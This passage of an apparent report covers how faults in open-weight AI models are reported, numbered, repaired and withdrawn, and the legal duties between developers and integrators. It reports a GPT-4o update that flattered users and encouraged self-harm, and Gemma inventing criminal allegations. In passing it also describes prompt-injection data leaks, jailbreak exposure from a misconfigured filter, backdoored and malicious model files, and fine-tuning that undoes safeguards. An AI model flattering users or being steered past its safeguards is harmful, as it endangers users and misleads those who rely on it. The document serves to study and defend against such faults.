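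The trial also showed how hard it can be to identify the faulty part of a system. Most reports concerned the filter, WildGuard. While reviewing them, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected it more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which left the system more open to jailbreaks. Participants could not see this setting, so they could have mistakenly blamed OLMo's weights for failures that the setting caused.

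For later programmes, McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template, public examples of successful reports and a way for reporters to label each output as safe or unsafe. Automatic scoring had confused participants more than it helped. The organisers relied heavily on talking to people in person, which a developer cannot easily do with integrators around the world. The hackers at DEF CON were also trying to break a model for money and reputation, whereas an integrator usually has a narrower complaint about a product that has stopped working.

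### Appeals, hazard numbers and notices

Sidhpurwala and colleagues built their 2024 proposal on coordinated flaw disclosure. They separate security vulnerabilities from safety hazards, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope. Vulnerabilities would stay in the CVE system, while hazards would go into a parallel system with its own numbers, called CFEs, for "common flaws and exposures".

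A reporter would go to the model's developer first. If the developer accepted the report, a neutral committee would assign the hazard a CFE number, and the developer would publish an advisory linked to a public record. If the developer refused, the reporter could appeal to a panel. The panel could ask for the developer's data to check whether the reporter's examples were biased, and could withhold sensitive data from the reporter. The clinic firm could request this check if the developer dismissed its 2,000 messages as unrepresentative.

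The plan leaves the panel's independence uncertain. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest staffing it at first with the committee that assigns the numbers, but say both bodies must be neutral or represent the main developers and reporters. They propose no way to make a developer comply with a ruling. A published ruling could still help integrators decide whether to keep using a model.

Experience with CVE records suggests that some disputes will remain unresolved. In October 2025 the CVE Program's board discussed records that are permanently in dispute, according to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others preferred to publish both sides and let users judge the risk in their own setting. Publishing both sides would suit the many disputes about models in which the failure rate is clear but the parties disagree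 about whether it is acceptable.

The last part of the proposal is a notice called a Hazards Exposure eXchange, or HEX. It adapts a format that software makers use to tell customers whether a vulnerability affects a product. A HEX notice would identify where the hazard arose and mark a use of the model as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation, with a reason. The clinic's fault might produce these entries:

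| Use of the model | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' messages by urgency | Affected | The model sometimes fails to recommend emergency help |
| The same use, with a separate rule that catches emergencies | Unaffected | The product has a safeguard |
| Summarising meeting notes | Unaffected | The product does not give medical advice |

"Unaffected" entries would spare many integrators from investigating a fault that cannot harm their users. But an entry can be wrong if the developer misunderstands a product, so integrators should check that the stated safeguard works in their own products.

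The CFE scheme does not appear to have taken hold. In June 2026 Longpre and colleagues still described the existing disclosure system as lacking precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning. For ordinary software, the CVE Program launched a pilot similar to HEX in April 2026, in which suppliers publish whether a vulnerability in a component affects their own products (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026). The pilot covers vulnerabilities but not unsafe behaviour, and nothing indicates that it grew out of the Red Hat proposal.

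### What the CVE system accepts

A CVE number is a shared name for a vulnerability, which lets people match reports of it from a researcher, a software maker and a customer's security scanner. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

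The table applies these rules to problems involving models. Its answers are interpretations, because the organisations that assign the numbers have some discretion and should generally agree when a supplier calls a fault in its own product a vulnerability.

| Problem | CVE number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes a product disclose private records | Yes, normally for the product | An attacker gains access to data |
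| Opening a model file runs malicious code | Yes, normally for the software that loads it | An attacker can take control of the machine |
| Someone has planted a backdoor in the weights | Possibly, for the model | The rules allow numbers for products altered to be malicious |
| A user gets round the model's trained refusals | Usually not | The rules exclude most ways past defences that are inherently imperfect |
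| A chatbot fails to recommend an ambulance | No | No security impact |

The pharmacy firm's hidden-text attack therefore has the best chance of getting a CVE number, though probably for the firm's assistant and not for the underlying model. A flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, is a close precedent. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The CVE record lists the affected versions of GitLab.

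Earlier decisions about machine-learning products were less consistent. Cattell and colleagues describe a CVE for a system from the security company Proofpoint, which attackers could exploit by building a copy of its model. Researchers also found a way past Cylance's malware detector, but CERT/CC issued only a note in that case. The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed its members on which cases should get a CVE number, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook, and it told the board that most problems arise in applications, not in models. The July 2026 forum dealt mainly with AI that finds bugs in ordinary software, and ended without clear agreement on wider changes to the programme.

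The CVE list is also a poor guide to how common faults in AI models are, because any count of its records leaves out faults that cannot get a CVE number. One such count, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), used a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about adversarial attacks on AI.

The argument for extending the system is mostly practical. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* points out that researchers may describe the same AI problem differently, which makes it harder to detect, track and repair. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program, which security teams already trust. Both companies sell security products and may gain from wider tracking, but an integrator could still search for a CVE number far more easily than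 for a discussion on a model's page.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to models. NVIDIA says a CVE should identify a specific weakness that somebody can repair, whereas any model can make errors or be manipulated by hostile prompts. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a malicious query because an application failed to check it. The fault is in the application, and a CVE against the database would not help anyone fix it. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for deliberately poisoned training data, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights.

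NVIDIA's objection is strong for jailbreaks that work on nearly every model, because a separate number for each would only record a known weakness again. It is less convincing for a fault that one version has and another lacks. The clinic firm can name the exact file and measure how often it fails, and other integrators could use a number to check whether they run the same weights. But the fault is not a security vulnerability, and stretching that term to cover it would send disputes about medicine, bias and offence to people trained to judge software attacks. Separate hazard numbers would avoid this, but someone would have to pay for staff with the right expertise and persuade developers to take part.

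## Repairing or withdrawing a model after its weights are public

A developer that accepts a report has to repair a model that other people hold copies of. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why this is harder with open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone who used its service. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not replace the copies people already had.

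Integrators therefore have to install a repair themselves, and the best remedy depends partly on how much work they are willing to do. Suppose the developer investigates the pharmacy firm's infant doses and finds that the model often fails to follow English prohibitions in a product's system prompt when users write in Portuguese. This fault could affect any product with Portuguese-speaking users.

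### Remedies that change the weights

The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model. The developer trains it further on Portuguese conversations in which it follows the prohibitions, then publishes the result under a new version number. This may correct the fault even for prohibitions that nobody has tested. The integrator then has to download the new weights, rerun its tests and replace the old copy in its product. The tests are important because a new version can introduce new faults, as the GPT-4o update did.

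Retraining is better at changing how a model responds than at removing what it has learned. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it. If a model reproduced someone's medical records, a little more training might only make it less likely to do so again.

The developer could instead publish small add-on weights, which the integrator loads alongside the original model. The most common kind, called LoRA, stores a correction as two small matrices, A and B. Where the model would normally use a matrix of weights W, the software uses

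W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the add-on for that matrix contains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. The download is small, and the integrator can remove the add-on if it causes trouble. But the developer trained BA to correct W, and an adapter's fine-tuning has changed W to W + D. A product built on the derivative would run W + D + BA, which the developer has never tested. The add-on may still work, but the integrator has to test it on the derivative.

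An add-on can also carry malicious code. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) examined a Hugging Face repository whose files were named like LoRA weights. When Ali opened them in a controlled setting, hidden code ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but the files were still public. An integrator should take add-ons only from an account it can link to the developer, and prefer a format such as safetensors, which stores weights without any code that could run when the file is opened.

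### Remedies that leave the weights alone

A separate safety filter checks what goes into a model or what comes out. Meta, for example, offers a filter model called Llama Guard to people who build on open models. The pharmacy firm could use a filter to block any answer that contains a dose for an infant, whatever the language. The developer cannot write that filter for everyone, because each product has its own prohibitions. Filters are better at blocking a dangerous answer than at adding missing information, such as the advice to call an ambulance that the clinic's chatbot left out.

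Unlike new weights, a filter also works with derivatives of the model, and fine-tuning the model does not alter it. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open model can easily switch its filter off. This is a serious weakness against people who want to misuse the model, but an integrator that asked for a repair has no reason to disable the filter. Mistakes in connecting it are a bigger concern, as the organisers of the OLMo trial discovered with WildGuard.

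Some faults need only a change to the recommended settings, such as the temperature, the chat template or the wording of the system prompt. The developer might find that the model obeys prohibitions in Portuguese if the system prompt repeats them in that language. An integrator could make this change in minutes, but only after hearing about it. Compressed files often include the chat template, so a correction like Meta's for Muse Glimmer does not reach anyone who keeps the earlier file.

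The developer can also revise the model card to warn that the model does not reliably follow prohibitions written in English when the conversation is in Portuguese. This does not change the model's behavior, but integrators can respond by adding a safeguard, dropping Portuguese or choosing another model. The revision helps only those who read the card again. People who adapted the model and copied the old card to their own pages may never update their copies.

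A public warning can reach integrators the developer cannot identify, including those who know the model by another name. It should list the affected revisions and file hashes, describe the failure, and include a test and a workaround. Each integrator must then check whether its model descends from an affected version. People could also learn from the warning how to get round a product's rules by writing in Portuguese, so the developer should have a workaround ready before publishing it. The developer might release the warning and the new prompt together, and retrained weights some weeks later.

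### Whether a repair survives fine-tuning

Adapters and integrators may fine-tune the repaired model and undo the repair without noticing. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They are mostly concerned with people who do this deliberately, and think developers can at best make it difficult. But they also cite studies in which harmless fine-tuning made models behave harmfully.

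The damage can also be unpredictable. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment described earlier, copies of the model complied with very different shares of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. But the experiment tested refusals that Meta had trained into the original release. It is only indirect evidence about repairs added after a report, which might be more or less durable.

How long a repair lasts probably also depends on the type of fault. Some of the most durable safeguards come from filtering the data before training. According to Casper and colleagues, current work suggests that these safeguards last better when developers filter out material on an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering has not produced durable safeguards for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, or for narrow scientific topics. Obeying a prohibition in Portuguese is a tendency,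 so fine-tuning could well undo a repair to it. Filtering is also a slow way to respond to a report, because the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

An adapter should therefore start from the repaired weights, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result for the old fault. The developer can help by publishing its test with the repair. If about 3,000 independent Portuguese conversations produce no failure, the failure rate in conversations of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. If the fault has returned, the adapter can try adding the developer's repair examples to its own training data.

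### One repair in three products

Suppose the developer publishes the retrained model as version 1.1, and three companies have products with the Portuguese fault.

The pharmacy firm's assistant calls a copy of the model on a cloud host. The firm has no weights to replace, so it depends on the host to install version 1.1. If the host keeps the same model name, the assistant may suddenly behave differently, and the firm has to rerun its tests to check that nothing else has broken. If the host offers version 1.1 under a new name, the assistant keeps using the faulty version until the firm changes the name in its software. The developer may know the host but not the firm, because the firm's account is with the host.

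An insurer runs a claims chatbot on its own servers and has pinned it to version 1.0, so its software always loads that exact revision. Companies do this so that a product doesn't change without their approval. When the developer publishes version 1.1, the chatbot keeps running version 1.0 until the insurer learns of the update, downloads it, tests it and changes the pinned revision. The developer may have only a record that somebody downloaded version 1.0 two years ago.

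A travel company has the hardest job. Its phone app contains a 4-bit copy of a derivative that an adapter fine-tuned for holiday bookings. Version 1.1 lacks the adapter's training and is too large for a phone. The adapter has to fine-tune it, and someone has to compress the result. The travel company then has to test the new file and release an update, which its customers have to install. If the adapter has lost interest, the company can fine-tune version 1.1 itself, add a filter or look for another model. The original developer has no record of the travel company, because the company never downloaded anything from it.

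The developer could publish a perfect repair and still leave all three products faulty. If version 1.1 had many downloads, the developer might also wrongly conclude that most products were safe, when many of those downloads came from new users.

### Reaching users the developer cannot name

A developer can ask people to register before they download a model. Partnership on AI suggests that developers consider making users accept the licence before they get access, and the developer could also collect an email address then. The address may belong to an engineer who has since changed jobs, and it does not show which product uses the model. Registration also misses everyone who gets the weights from a mirror or a derivative, and it may drive people who value their privacy to those copies.

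Repository alerts and mailing lists are less intrusive because users choose to receive them. A mailing list can also include people who use derivatives of the model. But a repository alert about a dangerous fault may look much like one about a spelling correction, and many people will ignore both. A list that carries only safety notices, with the affected versions in the subject line, would be easier to follow.

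The developer can also use lineage records, which show what models others have made from its own. IBM, for example, could post a warning on the pages of all 146 documented descendants of its Granite model. This would reach adapters, who would then have to tell the integrators that use their models. The records would omit derivatives whose makers did not name the parent model. Partnership on AI suggests that developers give their models digital fingerprints, such as identifiers embedded in the weights, which could help to find some of these derivatives. It cautions that determined people may remove the fingerprints. Even if a fingerprint identified a derivative, the developer would still not know which companies use it.

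Warnings about faulty weights are most likely to get lost on the way to products built on derivatives, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that hosts warn 90 per cent of their customers, and that registered email addresses reach 60 per cent of those who downloaded the original. Suppose also that 70 per cent of derivatives name their parent, half of the developers who made those derivatives pass the warning on, and 20 per cent of their users see it. The warning then reaches 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07, or 7 per cent, of the products built on derivatives.

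| How the product gets the model | Products | Share warned | Products warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted copy | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Official download | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Derivative | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39.5% | 395 |

Of the 605 products that receive no warning, 465 use derivatives. If the warning reached 90 per cent of registered users, 90 more products would receive it. Adapters could add another 105 by getting 80 per cent of their users to see it. The real proportions are unknown and may be very different, but a developer that improves only its own download page will miss many users.

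Alternatively, the developer could publish a list of faulty versions, identified by file hash, and the integrator's software could check it every day against the hashes of its own model and each known ancestor. The developer would not need to know who the integrator was. Companies already scan ordinary software for known vulnerabilities in this way. The approach would work only if integrators had recorded the ancestry of their models and developers kept the lists up to date, even for models they no longer supported.

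### What withdrawal stops

If a developer cannot repair a model, or the risk is too great to wait for a repair, it can withdraw the model. Partnership on AI wants developers and hosting platforms to plan the withdrawal steps in advance, and these steps have different effects.

| Step | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the official download | New downloads from that page | Saved copies, mirrors and derivatives |
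| Ending a hosted service | All use of the model through that service | Other hosts and downloaded copies |
| Changing the licence | Permission for people who get the model under the new terms | Often, use under the earlier licence, depending on its wording |
| Removing mirrors and derivatives from a platform | Public access to those copies on that platform | Private copies and copies on other sites |

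Removing a model's official page can accidentally disable some products that use the model. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Page 404 for huggingface.co/facebook/bart-large-mnli*, users discuss a period when Meta's models disappeared from the site. One user's old code failed when it tried to contact the missing page but worked when the computer was offline, apparently because the software then used files it had already saved. A product that contacts the page every time it starts could suddenly stop working, while a company that keeps the weights on its own server might not notice the removal.

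Only a hosting platform can remove other people's uploads from its site, and it may not act consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, an altered version of the open model GLM-5.3, but left up similar models from the same uploader. Partnership on AI says that enforcement depends on user accounts, so platforms have more control over people who upload models than over those who download them.

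Partnership on AI acknowledges in its checklist that none of these steps switches off a product that runs its own copy of the model. Only the integrator can do that, so a developer withdrawing a model has to persuade integrators to stop using it as well as remove the files.

### WizardLM-2 in 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and removed it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. They had missed a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces insulting, hateful or threatening text, but nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The team apologised in a post on X, which Android Authority reproduced, and said it was completing the test. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*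 (2024), which relayed a report by The Information.

Within a few hours, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to the publication.

OctoAI, which ran open models for its customers, kept offering WizardLM-2 after the withdrawal. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B and OctoAI planned to keep updating the service with the best such versions. A customer who knew only that name could have read about the withdrawal without realising it concerned their own product.

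OctoAI also had Vijil, a testing company, check the model for toxicity. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.3 per cent over nine categories, compared with 89.5 per cent for the model it came from. Both companies were promoting their services, and their table contains an error. It gives an older Mixtral model an overall score of 92.9, but that model's nine category scores average 98.5, slightly above WizardLM-2's average. The result is still some evidence that WizardLM-2 was not unusually toxic. In the days after the removal, integrators could learn more about the model's toxicity from a host than from Microsoft.

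### Gemma in 2025

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, was a much narrower withdrawal. Gemma had invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) recounts that when Gemma was asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, it responded with links to fake news articles. Blackburn had earlier questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about false claims linking her and the activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse.

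On 31 October 2025 Google announced on X that Gemma was no longer available in AI Studio. It gave a different reason from Blackburn's. Google said in the statement, which VentureBeat quotes, that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Developers could still use Gemma through an API and download its weights. The title of the OECD's incident record, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), could therefore mislead an integrator into thinking Google had withdrawn the whole model.

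Blackburn (2025) objected in a letter to Google's chief executive that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about copies already in use. She wrote that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and built it into hundreds of applications. She also reported Google's position that all language models sometimes invent facts and that the removal was a sufficient response.

If the main danger was that the public would mistake a developer's tool for a reference work, closing the easiest way to reach it was a sensible remedy. But an integrator could still put the same weights into a consumer product, where people would again ask factual questions. Blackburn argued that Google knew how to prevent the false answers, because Gemini, its main model, did not repeat the allegations. But Gemini is a different model inside a finished product, so its better answer does not show that Google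 could have corrected Gemma's weights in the same way.

Integrators with their own copies of Gemma could keep using them. Those who had built prototypes in AI Studio were worse off, and Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved their projects. Companies that kept using Gemma had to decide for themselves whether their products needed a filter or a source of verified facts.

### Mage-Flow in 2026

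A more recent removal left integrators with even less information. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported on 22 July that Microsoft had released Mage-Flow, a 4-billion-parameter model that creates and edits images, under an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Around the end of the month, Microsoft's pages for the model disappeared from Hugging Face. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an anonymous summary, reports that the official pages showed error messages while converted copies remained available elsewhere. Microsoft does not appear to have explained the removal publicly.

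Other people had already made copies. Comfy Org's *Mage-Flow* repackaged the model for a popular image-making program and included a compressed 8-bit version. Another user, M-vdBerg, posted a copy, also titled *Mage-Flow*, which they had downloaded around 30 July and describe as unmodified. M-vdBerg offers no safety review or support but promises to take the copy down if a rights holder asks.

The mirror includes Microsoft's model card and a checksum for each file, but the line for Microsoft's revision number still contains template placeholder text. An integrator can use the checksums to confirm that its download matches M-vdBerg's files, but it would need a copy or hash saved before the removal to confirm that the files match Microsoft's. Hugging Face does not track downloads of the mirror, so nobody can easily tell how many people use it.

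An integrator cannot sensibly decide what to do without knowing why the model was removed. If Microsoft had found a dangerous fault, the integrator might need to shut down its product. A copyright dispute might require a lawyer, and an administrative mistake would require no action. According to M-vdBerg, the original developers had released the model for research only, not for use in products, so an integrator should have been cautious even before the page disappeared.

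### When to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a model can harm integrators whose products work well. They may lose security updates, documentation and a place to ask questions, even if the fault does not affect them. A company that uses a model only to summarise meeting notes has little to gain if the developer withdraws it for giving bad medical advice. Replacing the model would require new tests and might introduce new faults.

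Withdrawing a model also deprives researchers and other integrators of evidence. An integrator that discovers a fault a year later may be unable to prove where the fault began without the original weights to test against. Removal can also draw attention to the model. OctoAI observed that interest in WizardLM-2 surged after Microsoft withdrew it, because people assumed that the model was toxic. Those who then turned to mirrors were less likely to see any later correction from the developer.

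Withdrawing a model can still be useful when copies survive. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, even if nothing can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Many integrators take the official version, and those who have not yet chosen a model are the easiest to protect. Closing the official page of a model with three million downloads a month could prevent a great deal of new use, even if many of those downloads are repeats by the same users. Ending a hosted service does even more, because it stops every product that relies on that service.

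A developer also should not keep distributing a file that it knows will harm people who open it. If the file runs malicious code or the weights reveal private records, the developer should remove it at once and ask platforms to remove the copies. The case for removal is weaker when a fault harms only some users and has a workaround, as with the Portuguese prohibitions. The developer could then make version 1.1 the default and keep version 1.0 available with a prominent warning, so that integrators have time to switch and can still compare the two.

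A developer that has to remove a model's files can keep the page and replace the download with a notice that gives the reason, the affected versions and their hashes, the unsafe uses, and a contact. It can also keep a private copy of the weights for researchers and for integrators that need to trace a fault. Software that downloads the model from that page will still fail, but an engineer who investigates will find out why.

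## What integrators and developers owe each other without a contract

The clinic firm downloaded its model under a public licence, a standard text that lets anyone use the weights on certain terms, and never negotiated with the developer. Most integrators of open models are in the same position. If the developer ignores the firm's report, or the firm doesn't report a dangerous fault, the other side has a legal complaint only if the licence or the general law provides one.

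### Permission or contract

Courts can treat a public licence as a bare permission or as a contract. Under a bare permission, the copyright owner lets people copy a work on conditions. Someone who breaks a condition infringes the copyright but has not promised the owner anything. Under a contract, both sides have agreed to the terms, and either can sue if the other breaks a promise.

Suppose a licence said "users must report safety faults". If the licence were a contract, the developer could sue an integrator that failed to report a fault for the loss this caused. If it were a bare permission, the developer would have to show that reporting was a condition of copying the model, and its claim would be for unlicensed copying.

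The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for model railways. The software's licence required anyone who distributed an altered version to credit the authors and describe the changes, and Matthew Katzer's company did neither. The trial court thought Jacobsen had at most a claim for breach of contract. The appeal court held that the requirements were conditions of the permission to distribute the software, so distributing it without meeting them could infringe copyright.

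Chae and colleagues cite the case for the view that open-source licences are one-sided grants that users do not have to accept. But the ruling does not prevent a licence from also being a contract. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a software company sue for breach of contract over a free licence. A developer may therefore be able to argue both that its licence is a one-sided grant and that it is a contract.

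To enforce a contract, the developer has to show that the integrator had notice of the terms and agreed to them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce terms that people could see only by scrolling past the download button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another found that a link near the buttons a customer clicked did not give enough notice, because nothing else drew attention to the terms.

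An engineer who downloads Llama 4 from Meta's page on Hugging Face has much less room to argue that they have no contract with Meta. Meta asks for a full legal name, a date of birth and an organisation, and under its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), either clicking "I Accept" or using the model counts as agreement. Agreement through use is harder to enforce against a firm that got a compressed derivative from a volunteer and never saw Meta's page. Anyone who passes on Llama or a derivative has to include the licence, but a volunteer may forget.

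Copyright may also be a weak basis for these licences. Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to protect model weights than source code, because copyright requires a human author, though no court has settled the question. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer can rely only on a contract.

### What four licences require

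Many developers release their models under the Apache License 2.0, a general software licence. Google announced in April that Gemma 4 was the first model in its family to use it (*Gemma 4*, 2026), and Meta chose it for Muse Glimmer in August. Earlier models from both companies keep their own terms. Meta's August 2026 change to the Llama 3 licence affected only web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

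The table compares Apache with the terms for Llama 4 and for Gemma models before Gemma 4, and with Open RAIL-M, a licence that allows free use except for a list of forbidden uses. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, wrote the version of Open RAIL-M in the table for any developer to adopt.

| Subject | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence and use policy | Older Gemma terms | BigScience Open RAIL-M |
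|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting faults to the developer | No clause | "Please report" | No clause in the main terms | No clause |
| Using the latest version | No clause | No clause | Google may update Gemma; users need not follow | Users must make "reasonable efforts" |
| Remote restriction | No clause | No clause | Google may restrict use it reasonably believes breaks the terms | Developer may restrict use that breaks the licence |
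| Termination | Patent rights only, if the user sues over patents | For any breach, or if the user brings certain intellectual-property claims | For any breach | Patent rights only, if the user sues over patents |
| Warranty from the developer | None | None | None | None |
| Support from the developer | None | None | None | None |
| Duty to answer a report | None | None | None | None |

These texts don't require developers to acknowledge a report, investigate it or repair the model. The closest thing to a duty to report is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which asks users to report violations, bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation.

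Meta would have only a weak argument that this request is binding. The licence incorporates the policy and requires users to adhere to it, but "Please report" reads as a request, with no deadline or stated penalty. Elsewhere in the policy users "agree" not to do certain things, and the licence uses "shall" for duties such as displaying "Built with Llama". The request also may not cover an ordinary wrong answer, since that may not lead to a violation of the policy.

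In a stronger clause of the policy, users agree not to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI systems. If the clinic's chatbot ran on Llama 4, the firm would have to warn patients once it knew that the model sometimes failed to recommend an ambulance. Meta could terminate the licence if the firm did not warn them. The firm would therefore have a clearer duty to tell patients about the fault than to tell Meta.

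Open RAIL-M is the only one of the four with a duty that helps repairs reach products. It requires integrators to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains the same sentence. Under such a licence, the insurer that pinned its chatbot to version 1.0 could not ignore version 1.1, but it might reasonably keep the old version while it tested the new one, or if the new one failed. The licence does not require the developer to announce new versions.

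The clauses on remote restriction have little practical effect on downloaded weights, because a developer can restrict use only through a service it controls. The developer also has no duty to do so. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide for people who adopt the licence, leaves enforcement to the developer's discretion. Both clauses cover only use that breaks the terms, so neither clearly lets a developer switch off a product whose owner has followed them but has a faulty copy of the model.

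Termination is, in principle, a stronger threat. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a user who loses the licence must delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. Meta likewise requires the user to delete the model and stop using it. But a developer cannot use these clauses to recall a faulty model from users who have complied with the terms.

### Terms that make reporting risky

An integrator should read its licence before it sends a report, because the report may reveal a breach. Open RAIL-M forbids using a model to give medical advice. If the clinic's model carried that licence, the developer would probably learn from a detailed account of the chatbot that the firm should not have built it. The RAIL Initiative suggests asking the developer for an exception if a forbidden use seems harmless, but the firm would do better to ask before launching the product.

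European companies face a similar problem with Llama 4. Its models are multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text, and the use policy withholds rights to multimodal models from companies whose main place of business is in the European Union. People in the EU may use a finished product that contains a Llama 4 model, but if a European firm built such a product and reported a fault in the model, it would be reporting on a model it had no licence to use.

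Llama's licence also contains an indemnity, in which the integrator agrees to cover Meta's legal costs and losses from any third party's claim related to the integrator's use of the model. If a patient sued Meta over the clinic's chatbot, Meta could ask the firm to pay, even if the fault was in the original weights. California law governs the licence, and courts there tend to read general indemnities narrowly when the protected company was itself actively negligent. If Meta had ignored an incident report, that could therefore help the firm resist Meta's demand for payment.

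The *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as listed in SPDX's catalogue of software licences, has no reporting clause, but its definition of "contribution" can affect what an integrator puts in a report. A contribution is work that someone intentionally submits for inclusion in the project, and can include messages on a public issue page about improving it. Unless the sender states otherwise, anyone may reuse a contribution under the same licence. A bare description of a failure probably does not qualify, but a set of test messages or a proposed repair might. An integrator that wants to limit the use of such material can mark it "Not a Contribution".

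### How many models have a use policy

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4 per cent had a permissive open-source licence, including 223 models under Apache and 63 under MIT. Only 21.2 per cent had a use policy. Fifteen per cent had no explicit licence, so their users could not point to any clear permission or promise of help.

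The share of the sample covered by use policies depends on whether Alibaba's policy for Qwen is counted. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so counting the policy would raise the share to about 40 per cent. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is whether an integrator would find the policy and could be bound by it. Chae and colleagues also argue that the Apache licence gives such broad rights that a separate use policy conflicts with it and may have no legal force.

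The survey did not count the models that had a contact for reports. A safety contact and a disclosure process appear only in the template that Chae and colleagues propose for future model cards. The presence of a use policy is a poor proxy for a contact, since a policy can omit one and an Apache-licensed model can still have a good one. The survey also predates Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, so use policies may now be less common among new models.

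Developers could add a duty to report to their licences. This would give integrators a clear rule, but the developer would rarely know when someone had broken it. Cautious integrators might also report every odd answer to protect themselves. A fairer clause would require reports only of serious faults that the integrator had reproduced on the original weights, and would commit the developer to respond to those reports. None of the four licences contains such a clause.

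### Negligence

The law can impose duties on people even without a contract. Under negligence law in the United States and similar legal systems, a company may have to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care towards people it could foreseeably injure. A patient can use this rule to sue the clinic firm, and perhaps the model's developer. The "as is" clauses in the licences do not prevent such a claim, because the patient never accepted them.

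Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that prevents only some of the harm, the right comparison is between its cost and the harm it prevents.

Take the earlier estimate that 80 patients a month might miss advice to call an ambulance. Suppose one in 400 of them suffers an injury that costs $1 million. The expected loss is

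80 × (1/400) × $1,000,000 = $200,000 a month.

In an invented example, a flaw causes $200,000 of harm a month. A public warning that costs the developer $5,000 and prevents a tenth of the harm would prevent $20,000 of it in the first month. Retraining might cost $500,000 and prevent 40 per cent of the harm, or $80,000 a month, so it would take more than six months to justify its cost. Courts seldom have such precise figures, but the example suggests why a developer that does nothing after a credible report has a weaker defence than one that publishes a warning and delays the repair.

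An integrator's report matters here because it changes what the developer knows. The developer can argue that nobody could have expected it to foresee a failure, but that argument is harder to make once it has received a dated message with a test it could have run. This gives developers a reason to take reports seriously, but also a reason not to invite them. Avoiding reports is still risky, because a court can also consider what a careful developer should have known.

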